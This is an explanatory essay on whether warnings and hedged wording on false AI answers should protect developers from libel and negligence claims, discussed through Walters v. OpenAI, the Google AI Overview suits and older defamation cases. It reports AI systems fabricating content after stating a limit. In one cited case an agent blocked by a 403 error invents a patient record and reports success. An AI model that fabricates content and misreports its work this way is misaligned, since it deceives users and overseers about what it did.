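# Whether hedged false statements by AI systems should shield developers from liability

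## What a hedged false statement is and how it leads to a legal claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a model may invent facts, sources or whole stories when it lacks reliable information. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations. Developers warn users about them in their terms of use and on the screen, and some answers also express doubt about their own accuracy. If someone harmed by a false answer sues, the developer can point to the warning. Lawyers disagree about whether the warning should shield the developer, meaning that it would defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed.

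Part of the difficulty is that invented text looks just like accurate text. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) noted that false reports of crimes came with made-up quotations from reputable newspapers, and that people had reason to believe them because the same chatbot was accurate on so much else. Courts have not settled on a response. The law firm Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (June 2026) described the first American suits as struggling, especially where the developer had displayed a disclaimer. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (June 2026) reported that Google is challenging a German court's ruling that it is liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results.

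### Kinds of hedge

A hedge is any wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim or warns that it may be wrong. The broadest kind is the standing disclaimer, a general warning that appears with every answer or in the terms of use. OpenAI's terms, quoted in a commentary by AEI, a Washington think tank, warn that "[o]utput may not always be accurate" and that users should not treat it as their sole source of truth. The same warning covers right and wrong answers alike, and a user may have accepted it months before asking the question at issue.

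An in-line hedge is part of the answer and qualifies a particular claim. It can be a single softening word such as "somewhat" or "possibly", the examples given in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), or a clause such as "if I recall correctly". Readers infer different degrees of confidence from different wordings. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how much confidence various sentences conveyed, on a scale from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" scored between 45 and 65. A flat statement about where two people first met scored 70 to 85, and a sentence opening with "I'm positive" scored 85 to 95. These are only a few illustrative items, but the hedged date still scored near the middle of the scale. A hedged accusation that conveyed that much confidence could do harm, since an even chance that an accountant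 is an embezzler would be enough to make a client leave.

Some systems instead state a probability, such as "I am 70% sure", or a score on a fixed scale. Numbers are easy to check against results, so researchers use them to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. But numbers don't always convey doubt more faithfully than words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes, including 300 whose clues left the answer open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these 300 when it answered in ordinary words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. Larger models may well behave differently.

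Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know" without offering a guess. On the factual questions of *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave answers consistent with the facts equally often, 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained more, and it hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with Gemma's 59%. But abstaining makes a model less useful, and three other models in the same test declined to answer about half the questions. A model can also answer only part of a question. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question about trade talks whose outcome the model has no information about. The model can report that the talks took place and add that it does not have information on how they ended. If it instead professes uncertainty about everything, including whether the talks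 took place, that answer is also inaccurate, because it disclaims facts the model has.

The most awkward pattern for the law is hedge-then-fabricate, in which an answer states a limit ("I cannot open that file") and then invents the content anyway. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia libel suit that OpenAI won in 2025, ChatGPT had warned a journalist that it could not open a linked court complaint, then invented a summary of it. The best measurements of this pattern come from programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible requests, many of them for software packages that do not exist. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of their responses. Of all the hallucinations, 66% came with no caveat, while in 19% the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible and then produced the code. The hedged share was 4% for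 the two oldest models and 29% for the three that hallucinated least, which the paper interprets as a sign that models learn to notice a bad request before they learn to refuse it. The percentages are rough, because human labels matched the automated judge on this kind of detail only 67% of the time. If the trend is real, hedge-then-fabricate will make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

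An AI system can also fabricate information after hitting a known obstacle and present it without a hedge. In a case from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) tried to download a patient's file from a hospital archive and got a "403 Forbidden" error. It then made up a medically plausible record, extracted "data" from it, and reported that it had created the file successfully.

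*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers carried no in-line hedge. A legal rule that gives weight only to in-line hedges would therefore affect a minority of errors, while a rule that gives weight to standing disclaimers would affect practically all of them.

### One accusation in six versions

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about an accountant called Dana Reed, and the assistant replies that she was charged with embezzlement in 2021. No prosecutor has ever charged her with anything. The reply could take any of these forms.

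| Version | What the user reads | Kind of hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021." | None |
| Footer | The same sentence, with "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the page | Standing disclaimer |
| May be wrong | "I may be wrong, but Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021." | General in-line hedge |
| Could not open | "I could not open the court record, but Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021." | Hedge-then-fabricate |
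| Guessing | "I found no record and am guessing from a similar name, but Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021." | In-line hedge that discloses the basis of the claim |
| Refusal | "I have no reliable information about criminal charges against Dana Reed, and I won't guess." | Abstention |

The "could not open" version is arguably worse than the vaguer "may be wrong", because it implies that a court record about Reed exists. From the "guessing" version, the user learns that there is no evidence, and even how the mistake probably arose. Such mistakes do happen. In a suit against Microsoft that Quinn Emanuel describes, Bing's AI summary merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Only the refusal leaves the accusation out, and even a refusal would accuse Reed if it were worded as "I can't discuss the charges against Dana Reed".

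### Who is harmed

The false sentence can hurt two kinds of people. One is the user, who might own a small business, turn Reed away because of the answer, hire a worse accountant and lose money. The user chose to consult the assistant, accepted its terms and had the warning on the screen. Real claims by users tend to involve higher stakes. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

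The other is Reed herself. She never saw the warning, agreed to nothing, and may not learn of the answer until clients start to leave. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges a similar harm. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of its complaint, a Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and customers cancelled contracts. The company is seeking more than $100 million.

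A warning lets the user check the statement, by looking at a court register or asking Reed, but it helps Reed only if it changes what other people believe about her. Those people may not see it. If the user copies the sentence into an email to a business partner, the email will probably include a hedge written into the sentence but not one in the page footer.

### The legal routes

Reed's natural claim is defamation. Under US law, she must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to a third party, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed her reputation. If the law treats the AI company as the speaker, delivering the statement to a single user may count as publication.

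A hedge first affects what a statement is taken to mean. Courts decide this by asking how a reasonable reader, a hypothetical ordinary person, would have understood the words. If that reader would not have taken the answer as stating a fact, the claim fails. According to Law360's *Google* (2026), Google argued to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts. It made a similar argument in Delaware against Robert Starbuck, an activist who alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual-assault accusations and a criminal record for him. In Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge refused to dismiss the case. The complaint did not mention the disclaimers, and without evidence the court could not tell "what disclaimer was presented to whom". Google can still raise the argument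 at a later stage. The judge also noted that a Delaware plaintiff need not show that the recipient believed the statement, so a single sceptical user would not defeat Reed's claim there.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether she is a private person or a public figure. A private person such as Reed generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. For an AI developer, that could depend on what safeguards against false accusations were available and whether the company used them. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. If Reed were a well-known politician, she would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil plaintiffs usually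 have to meet. If the defendant were a company, she would also have to show that the people there who were responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

A warning can count for or against a developer on the question of fault. It is some evidence of care, and Google argued in Delaware that its warnings negate any inference of malice. But a human writer who published "I found no record and am guessing, but she was charged" would come close to confessing recklessness. A language model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so the question becomes what the company's staff knew. A general notice that AI makes mistakes is a weak defense against someone who has already reported the mistake. Starbuck alleges that he told Google's legal department about false outputs before the answers he is suing over appeared.

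The last element is damage. A hedge may prevent any harm if it leads the user to check the statement, but not if the user ignores it. How much this matters depends on the state. Delaware does not require plaintiffs to prove particular financial losses for some categories of defamatory statement, whereas Tennessee requires proof of actual injury, though emotional distress can be enough.

The user who turned Reed away has a different claim, negligent misrepresentation. It usually requires that the defendant, in the course of business, carelessly supplied false information for others to use, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and lost money. A hedge matters most to the question of reliance. Someone who read "I found no record and am guessing" and acted without checking will struggle to show that the reliance was justified. The footer is a harder case, because the same user has seen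 it under many correct answers. Reed cannot easily bring this claim herself, because she did not rely on the false statement.

Product liability concerns the system rather than the individual statement. The plaintiff must show that a product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings and that the defect caused an injury, typically bodily harm or damage to property. That suits a claim like the pastor's better than one like Reed's, and whether a chatbot's answers count as a product at all is contested. A good warning may answer a claim that the developer failed to warn, but it is a weaker answer to a claim that the system was badly designed because it predictably produces harmful falsehoods. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) predicts that plaintiffs will try this design theory.

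Under consumer-deception law, the test is whether a company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to the consumer's choice. Deception cases often target the marketing as much as any one answer. A hedge's effect on the element of meaning depends on whether it changed the overall impression. A small footer may do little to correct the impression left by advertising that presents the assistant as a reliable researcher.

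In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects website operators from liability for content that someone else provided. This protection depends on who created the content, regardless of how heavily it is hedged, and courts have not settled whether a model's output is the company's own.

### Four positions

Those who favour a shield draw on the law of misrepresentation, arguing that a person who was told an answer might be wrong cannot fairly claim to have taken it as fact. Others draw on libel's repetition rule, under which people are responsible for an accusation they repeat even if they attribute it to rumour, and conclude that a hedged accusation is still an accusation. Some take a narrower view based on US securities law, where a warning specific enough to the real risk can protect a failed forecast from liability. They would give weight to "I found no record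 and am guessing from a similar name" but little or none to a general warning in the footer. Others, drawing on product liability, put less weight on the wording and ask whether the developer could reasonably have built the system to avoid making the false statement.

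## Why some hold that a warning should protect the developer

Supporters of a shield argue first that a warning changes what an answer means, because someone who has just read that answers may be invented will treat the next one as a lead to check rather than as a fact. OpenAI argued this in *Walters*, the Georgia suit over the court complaint that ChatGPT could not open. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relied on older American cases about human publishers. A federal appeals court had held in 1980 that judges must give weight to a publisher's cautionary terms. In *Pace v. Baker-White* (2020), a federal court in Pennsylvania concluded that a disclaimer full of phrases such as "could" and "we believe" kept a statement from having a defamatory meaning. The closest match for a chatbot's footer is *Eros v. Mangrove Partners* (2021), in which a New York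 court rejected a claim over a statement with a disclaimer about the accuracy of any information reported.

Supporters also regard the warning itself as a precaution. OpenAI's expert witness, Christopher Jules White, stated in his report that a developer could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers that a model writes in near real time, and that trying to do so would undercut the model's main benefit, producing new text in seconds. The user is often better placed to check an answer, because the user knows why it matters and may have the relevant document. On this view, it is sensible for a developer that cannot check each answer to warn the user to do so.

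AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defended the Georgia ruling for related reasons. It predicts that the ruling will encourage companies to warn users repeatedly and work on reducing errors, and encourage journalists to verify chatbot output. Victims could still sue a newspaper that printed an invented accusation without checking it. But the business owner who turned Dana Reed away printed nothing, so the developer is Reed's only realistic defendant. The incentive to reduce errors also looks weak, because it comes from the part of the ruling that examined OpenAI's engineering, and a developer that could win on its warnings alone would never need that part.

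The other main argument concerns strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. According to White, every major language model then available to the public could contradict even a document the user had supplied. Supporters argue that a developer that had to pay each time a warned user received a damaging false answer would be paying for a known property of the technology. The judge in *Walters* agreed, writing that on the plaintiff's theory a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", whatever care it took (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

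Yet even a private person such as Reed generally has to prove negligence, so a careful developer could win without a shield. A shield would let the developer win more quickly and cheaply, which has some value. Goldman, a law professor, points out that any appeal to industry standards raises expensive questions of fact, such as what the industry is and whether the defendant should have adopted newer techniques. A court that ruled on the disclaimer alone would avoid these questions, but it would also protect developers who had been careless.

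### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Supporters of a shield most readily cite the ruling in *Walters*. The details of the case matter because few users resemble the one involved, Frederick Riehl. He edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He had been friends for more than a decade with Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns on the same issue. On 3 May 2023 the Foundation sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State. It sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint.

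OpenAI's brief is one side's account, but it quotes the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony. It gives this sequence:

1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He closed that conversation and began another.
2. He pasted a web link to the complaint and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read or retrieve documents.
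3. He entered the same link again with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, stated that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the Foundation.
4. He asked whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT supplied one, which described Walters as the Foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.
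6. Later he asked for news reports about the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information on such reports.
7. The Foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, told Riehl by phone that the story was made up. Riehl then asked ChatGPT to explain the mismatch, and it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters.

Only one of the in-line warnings came before the accusation. ChatGPT then contradicted it twice, by stating that it had reviewed the document and by answering yes when Riehl asked if it could read the link. A user who believed the "yes" would have had reason to think the earlier limit no longer applied. The other warning, about the knowledge cutoff, came only after ChatGPT had named Walters. The judge nonetheless counted both warnings in OpenAI's favour, according to the passages of her order that AEI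 quotes.

Riehl had also seen several standing disclaimers. He accepted OpenAI's terms of use when he opened his account in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the incident. Those terms warned of output that "does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and advised users to check its accuracy, including by human review. A similar warning appeared below the text box throughout the conversation.

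Riehl's prior knowledge was at least as important. He had the real complaint and had read the press release. He knew Walters had never been the Foundation's treasurer, and he had received what he called "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before. He testified that he immediately recognised the first summary as wrong. He searched online for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. Within about ninety minutes, as Quinn Emanuel notes, he had established that the output was untrue. He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each re-entered his prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again.

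Riehl testified that for part of the conversation he suspected ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in nonpublic files. This is awkward for OpenAI, which put the testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user would have thought so. But Riehl had about as many reasons for doubt as any user could have, and he still wondered for a while whether his friend faced a real accusation. His testimony fits the claim that warned readers check what they read better than it fits the claim that they take none of it as fact.

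#### The three grounds of judgment

Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let the case proceed in a short order without detailed reasons, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. After the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, available when the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds for the decision.

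One of Cason's grounds was that a reasonable person who knew what Riehl knew would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as a statement of fact. She relied on the warnings together with Riehl's experience and knowledge. In a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, she wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This modest conclusion describes a person who checks before believing and leaves open what happens when someone doesn't check. She also gave weight to Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. OpenAI had argued that under Georgia law a statement cannot be defamatory if nobody who read it took it as factual.

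The ruling on fault depended less on the warnings. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He also did not rebut White's report, which described OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output, including training on enormous amounts of data and further training on human feedback. Cason treated the warnings as additional evidence of care. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

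The claim also failed on damages. Walters testified that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. Georgia law normally presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

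| Ground | What the warnings contributed | What came from Riehl or Walters | Evidence about OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Terms of use, on-screen notice, and in-line statements about the link and the cutoff date | Riehl had the complaint, knew ChatGPT's habits and did not believe the output | None |
| Fault | Supporting evidence of care | Walters was a public figure and offered no evidence of the proper standard | Expert evidence that Walters did not rebut |
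| Damages | None | Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm and had requested no retraction | None |

Without the warnings, OpenAI would still have won on damages and very probably on fault, so *Walters* is not strictly an example of warnings shielding a developer. The warnings mattered most to the question of what the output meant, and even there Cason did not have to decide how a reader who had no connection to the Foundation and did not have the complaint would have understood the same words.

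Both admirers and critics of the ruling tend to read it more broadly than this. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, reported that Cason had adopted all of OpenAI's arguments. But Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had made a broader suggestion earlier in the case, that a model's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions. OpenAI also argued that it had not published anything to a third party, citing in part terms of use that make users responsible for their outputs. Its later brief relied instead on context, fault and damages, and Cason's phrase "a reasonable user like Riehl" suggests that the ruling did not adopt a theory about every output and every user.

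Goldman called the lawsuit "terrible" and thought it offered only limited insights into when developers might be liable. One was that a user's knowledge of hallucinations may make a statement less likely to count as defamatory, and another was that such lawsuits would be pointless if disclaimers alone were enough. He was also uneasy about the ruling's reliance on industry practice, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard courts would measure it against, while a smaller developer might struggle to keep up. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considered the case worth revisiting for what it left unresolved. The decision came from a single state trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere.

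### Users who rely on a false answer

Supporters of a shield can cite a much older precedent for cases where a user loses money by acting on an answer. Hedley Byrne, an English advertising agency, was placing orders for a client called Easipower and would have to pay for them itself if Easipower did not. The agency had its own bank ask Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller replied favourably but said it gave the information "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

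In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, accepted that someone who gives careless information can owe compensation for purely financial loss even without a contract. The duty arises when the speaker accepts responsibility for the information and the listener reasonably relies on it. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, still lost because Heller, a bank, had declined responsibility in the same letter that contained the credit reference. The judges could not treat the bank as accepting a duty it had expressly refused.

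The business owner who asked about Reed is in much the same position as the agency. The developer warns in its terms and footer that answers may be wrong, so the owner can't easily claim that it vouched for them. The comparison is imperfect because Heller's disclaimer was part of one considered reply to one inquiry, whereas a footer appears under every answer, including thousands of accurate ones. The agency was also a commercial firm that knew how far to rely on a banker's reference.

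English law later limited this defence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if the notice is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a mortgage lender hired a firm of surveyors to value a modest house that a Mrs Smith wanted to buy. She paid for the valuation and received a copy, which included a disclaimer of responsibility. Like most buyers of such houses, she did not commission her own survey. The surveyor had failed to notice that the chimneys had lost their support, and they later collapsed into the house.

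The surveyors argued that, as in *Hedley Byrne*, the disclaimer had prevented any duty from arising. The House of Lords held that the Act covered disclaimers of that kind too, and that this one was unreasonable. Lord Griffiths, one of the judges, asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and which side could better bear or insure against the loss.

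When the adviser is a chatbot, some of those questions favour the user and others the developer. Users cannot negotiate the terms, and a large developer can spread the cost of errors far more easily than one small business can absorb it. But answering any question on any subject is much harder than valuing a modest house, and the owner could have checked a court register or telephoned Reed. The 1977 Act would still apply to the owner as a business user. For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has replaced it with a test of fairness and kept the ban on excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. If a case like that of the Florida pastor with the embolism arose in England, a disclaimer could not exclude the developer's liability for negligence, although it might still be evidence that the developer took care.

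If Reed herself sues, *Hedley Byrne* does not help the developer, because she never saw a disclaimer. Supporters of a shield then have to return to the argument about meaning.

### The argument in later cases

Google has since relied on *Walters* in motions to dismiss two libel suits, and both courts denied the motions. In a motion to dismiss, a defendant asks the court to reject a claim on the complaint alone, assuming the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove anything to defeat the motions, and neither court found Google liable.

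In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist's Delaware suit over 22 outputs, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to let Google's warnings end the case. Google had asked the court to take judicial notice of the warnings, which means accepting their contents as fact without formal proof. Adams declined because nothing in the record showed which warnings users had seen.

Adams also called *Walters* "inapposite", or not a fitting comparison. The Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when the parties obtain evidence from each other, so it had a record of the warnings that Riehl saw. Starbuck also makes a different accusation, alleging that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him and did nothing after he complained. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. If Starbuck could prove deliberate falsehood, it is hard to see why a notice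 about mistakes should help Google.

Google also cited its AI's unreliability to challenge part of Starbuck's evidence. His complaint relies on an output in which the AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of routinely misrepresenting the truth about him and then ask the court to believe this number. That seems a fair objection, but Adams had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour and let the allegation stand. Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably succeed, a lower standard than in federal courts.

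The complaint also describes two people who approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other said they believed Starbuck had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If Google shows that these people saw a warning, their testimony could show how it affected their understanding. Starbuck's lawyer has acknowledged that they may be hard to identify.

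The federal case in Illinois, *Keene v. Google*, tests whether the argument holds for ordinary search users. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in the 1990s and earned a pardon by gathering evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer. He alleges that searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in May and June 2025 produced AI Overviews stating that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such statement.

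Google made the argument about ordinary users that the legal news service Mealey's had reported in January 2026. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin ruled that Keene could proceed over three of the four AI Overviews in his complaint. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. Google pointed to a notice that AI Overviews "may include mistakes", but Keene's complaint did not include it, and Keene said his lawyer's test searches had shown no disclaimer. Durkin treated this as a dispute of fact and analysed the statements as if there had been no warning.

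Durkin then explained why he doubted that *Walters* would apply to a search engine. Riehl had chosen to ask a language model to write something for him and had received many signs that the result was false, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Google had described search as a way to connect users to "relevant and reliable information". Google argued that users could have discovered the error by following the link to Wikipedia. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would not look further without a reason to doubt the Overview, and that its citations implied they had no need to.

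That reasoning is a more serious problem for supporters of a shield than the missing disclaimer. Google can put the notice into evidence later, but people will still use a search engine to look for facts. Durkin did not consider how much a short notice would matter in that setting, so the question remains open. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he has added more Overviews, dated as late as 28 September, and that he must prove actual malice as a limited public figure. Google had not responded when that report appeared a day later.

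Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reported in July 2025 that Google had moved the suit by the solar company Wolf River Electric, *LTL LED v. Google*, to federal court in Minnesota. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2025) said on 28 October 2025 that a motion to send the case back to state court was still pending. In Germany, ASIS (2026) reported that the Munich court that ruled against Google in June 2026 held that a disclaimer was not enough.

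For developers, the immediate effect of the two American rulings is procedural. Developers may still persuade a jury, or a judge at summary judgment, that a warning changed what readers understood. But they will first have to prove who saw which warning and when, so they lose much of the speed and savings that a shield is meant to provide.

### How the position applies to Dana Reed

Supporters of a shield would rank the six versions of the Reed answer by how clearly each signals that the accusation is not an established fact. They would not protect the bare sentence, and the refusal needs no protection. A developer with a warning in its terms of use would argue, however, that the warning applies to every answer, including the bare sentence.

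"Guessing" is the easiest version for them to defend, because the user learns that the accusation has no source from the sentence that contains it. Riehl had to work that out for himself about ChatGPT's summary. "May be wrong" also qualifies the accusation directly, but it gives no reason for doubt, and a user could take it as ordinary modesty. "Could not open" is the closest to *Walters*. It favours the developer more in one respect, since no later "yes" contradicts the stated limit. But unlike Riehl, the business owner has no copy of a real complaint and does not know Reed well enough to recognise the story as false.

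The footer version shows how far a supporter is willing to extend *Walters*. Its on-screen warning is very similar to the one Riehl saw, but Cason also relied on Riehl's experience, the in-line warnings and the document in Riehl's possession, none of which is present in the footer version. If the answer appeared at the top of a page of search results, Durkin's description of a person looking for facts would fit the owner better than Cason's description of Riehl does.

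The shield makes most sense against the owner's own claim for the cost of hiring a worse accountant, because the owner saw the hedge, could have checked, and chose not to. Even a hedge as brief as "may be wrong" might defeat that claim. It is more doubtful that the footer would, and in England the footer would have to pass the test of reasonableness.

Reed's claim is harder for supporters because the developer would lack most of what helped OpenAI in *Walters*. She is a private person, so she would not need to prove actual malice. She has lost clients, so she would not concede that she was unharmed. She could also hire an expert to testify about what a careful developer would have done. If she proved negligence, the developer would have to rely on the warning alone, which OpenAI did not have to do in *Walters*.

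Supporters can reply that a user who understands a sentence as an unverified guess has not learned a "fact" about Reed, and that her reputation is safe if the user treats the guess as worthless. This argument does not require Reed to accept terms she never saw. But the owner turned her away, and if the answer was the reason, the owner gave it some weight despite the hedge. The developer must then argue that a reasonable reader would have given it none. If that argument succeeds, Reed bears the loss from a mistake that the developer's system made and an unreasonable reader believed.

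## Why others hold that a hedged accusation is still an accusation

Opponents of a shield point out that Reed never accepted the warning, so the developer can use it against her only by arguing that it changed what the business owner understood. Judges heard that argument about phrases such as "allegedly" and "rumour has it" long before chatbots existed, and they have usually rejected it.

### The repetition rule

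Under the repetition rule, a person who passes on an accusation is as liable for it as the person who first made it. Naming the source is no defence. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, even a speaker who adds that they don't believe the story can be liable. In the English case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin explained that a newspaper that puts "it is rumoured that" in front of a libel must defend itself by proving that the rumour was true, not just that it existed.

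The reasons for the rule are practical. If attribution were a defence, everyone who spread a story could avoid liability by naming whoever told them, and the victim would have to find the person who started it. People also act on rumours. A parent who hears that a childminder "is said to" have hurt a child will probably find someone else without waiting for proof, and the childminder will lose the work.

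*Cianci v. New Times* (1980) applied these ideas to a magazine that had never directly called anyone guilty. In 1978 *New Times* reported that a woman had accused Vincent Cianci, the mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, of raping her at gunpoint twelve years earlier, when he was a law student. The article said she had dropped the matter after receiving $3,000. A trial judge dismissed Cianci's libel suit, but a federal appeals court revived it. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that readers could take the article to mean that Cianci had committed the rape and then paid to avoid prosecution. He added that it "would be destructive of the law of libel" if writers could escape liability for accusing people of crimes by using the words "I think".

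The same court had recently created an exception for neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible organisation makes against a public figure. Judge Friendly refused to apply it because a jury could find that the magazine had taken the accuser's side. The exception is narrow, and many American courts have never adopted it.

The US Supreme Court quoted Friendly's remark with approval in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio, had testified about a brawl at one of his team's matches. A local sports columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Court held that the Constitution gives no blanket protection to statements labelled as opinion. "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can damage Jones as much as "Jones is a liar",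 because listeners assume that the speaker knows something to support it. The test is whether the words state or imply a fact that someone could prove false, as an accusation of perjury does.

*Milkovich* also offers developers some help. The Court kept the protection for satire, exaggeration and other statements that nobody could reasonably take as factual. Justice William Brennan agreed with the majority about the law but dissented on how it applied to the column. He thought the columnist had told readers what he knew and made clear where he began guessing. American courts still often protect a conclusion when the writer has fully and accurately disclosed the facts behind it, but a bare "I think" gives readers no such facts to assess.

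### How a qualification can weaken a charge

English courts give qualifications some weight through the principle of "bane and antidote", which a judge named in 1835. If one part of a publication damages someone and another part removes the damage, the court reads the two together.

*Charleston v News Group* (1995) concerned a *News of the World* article that showed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The text explained that the pictures came from a computer game whose makers had used the actors' faces without permission. The actors argued that many people look only at headlines and pictures. The House of Lords rejected their claim because English libel law gives a publication a single meaning, the one an ordinary reader would take from the whole of it. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, warned publishers that an ordinary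 reader might not notice a correction tucked away further down an article, in which case it would not protect them.

The correction in *Charleston* was also complete, since anyone who finished the article knew the pictures were fake. Someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" under an answer about Reed still doesn't know whether a prosecutor charged her.

A qualification that does not remove an accusation may still make it less serious. In *Lewis*, newspapers reported that the police fraud squad was looking into a company, and the House of Lords held that an ordinary reader would not infer guilt from an inquiry alone. In *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), Elaine Chase, a children's nurse, sued *The Sun* over a report that police were investigating her in connection with the deaths of patients. Lord Justice Brooke developed the distinction in *Lewis* into a scale of three meanings that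 such a report can have, which English lawyers now call the Chase levels.

| Meaning | An example about Reed | What a defendant must prove to rely on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Reed embezzled money." | That she did |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect Reed of embezzlement." | Facts that justified the suspicion, usually about her own conduct |
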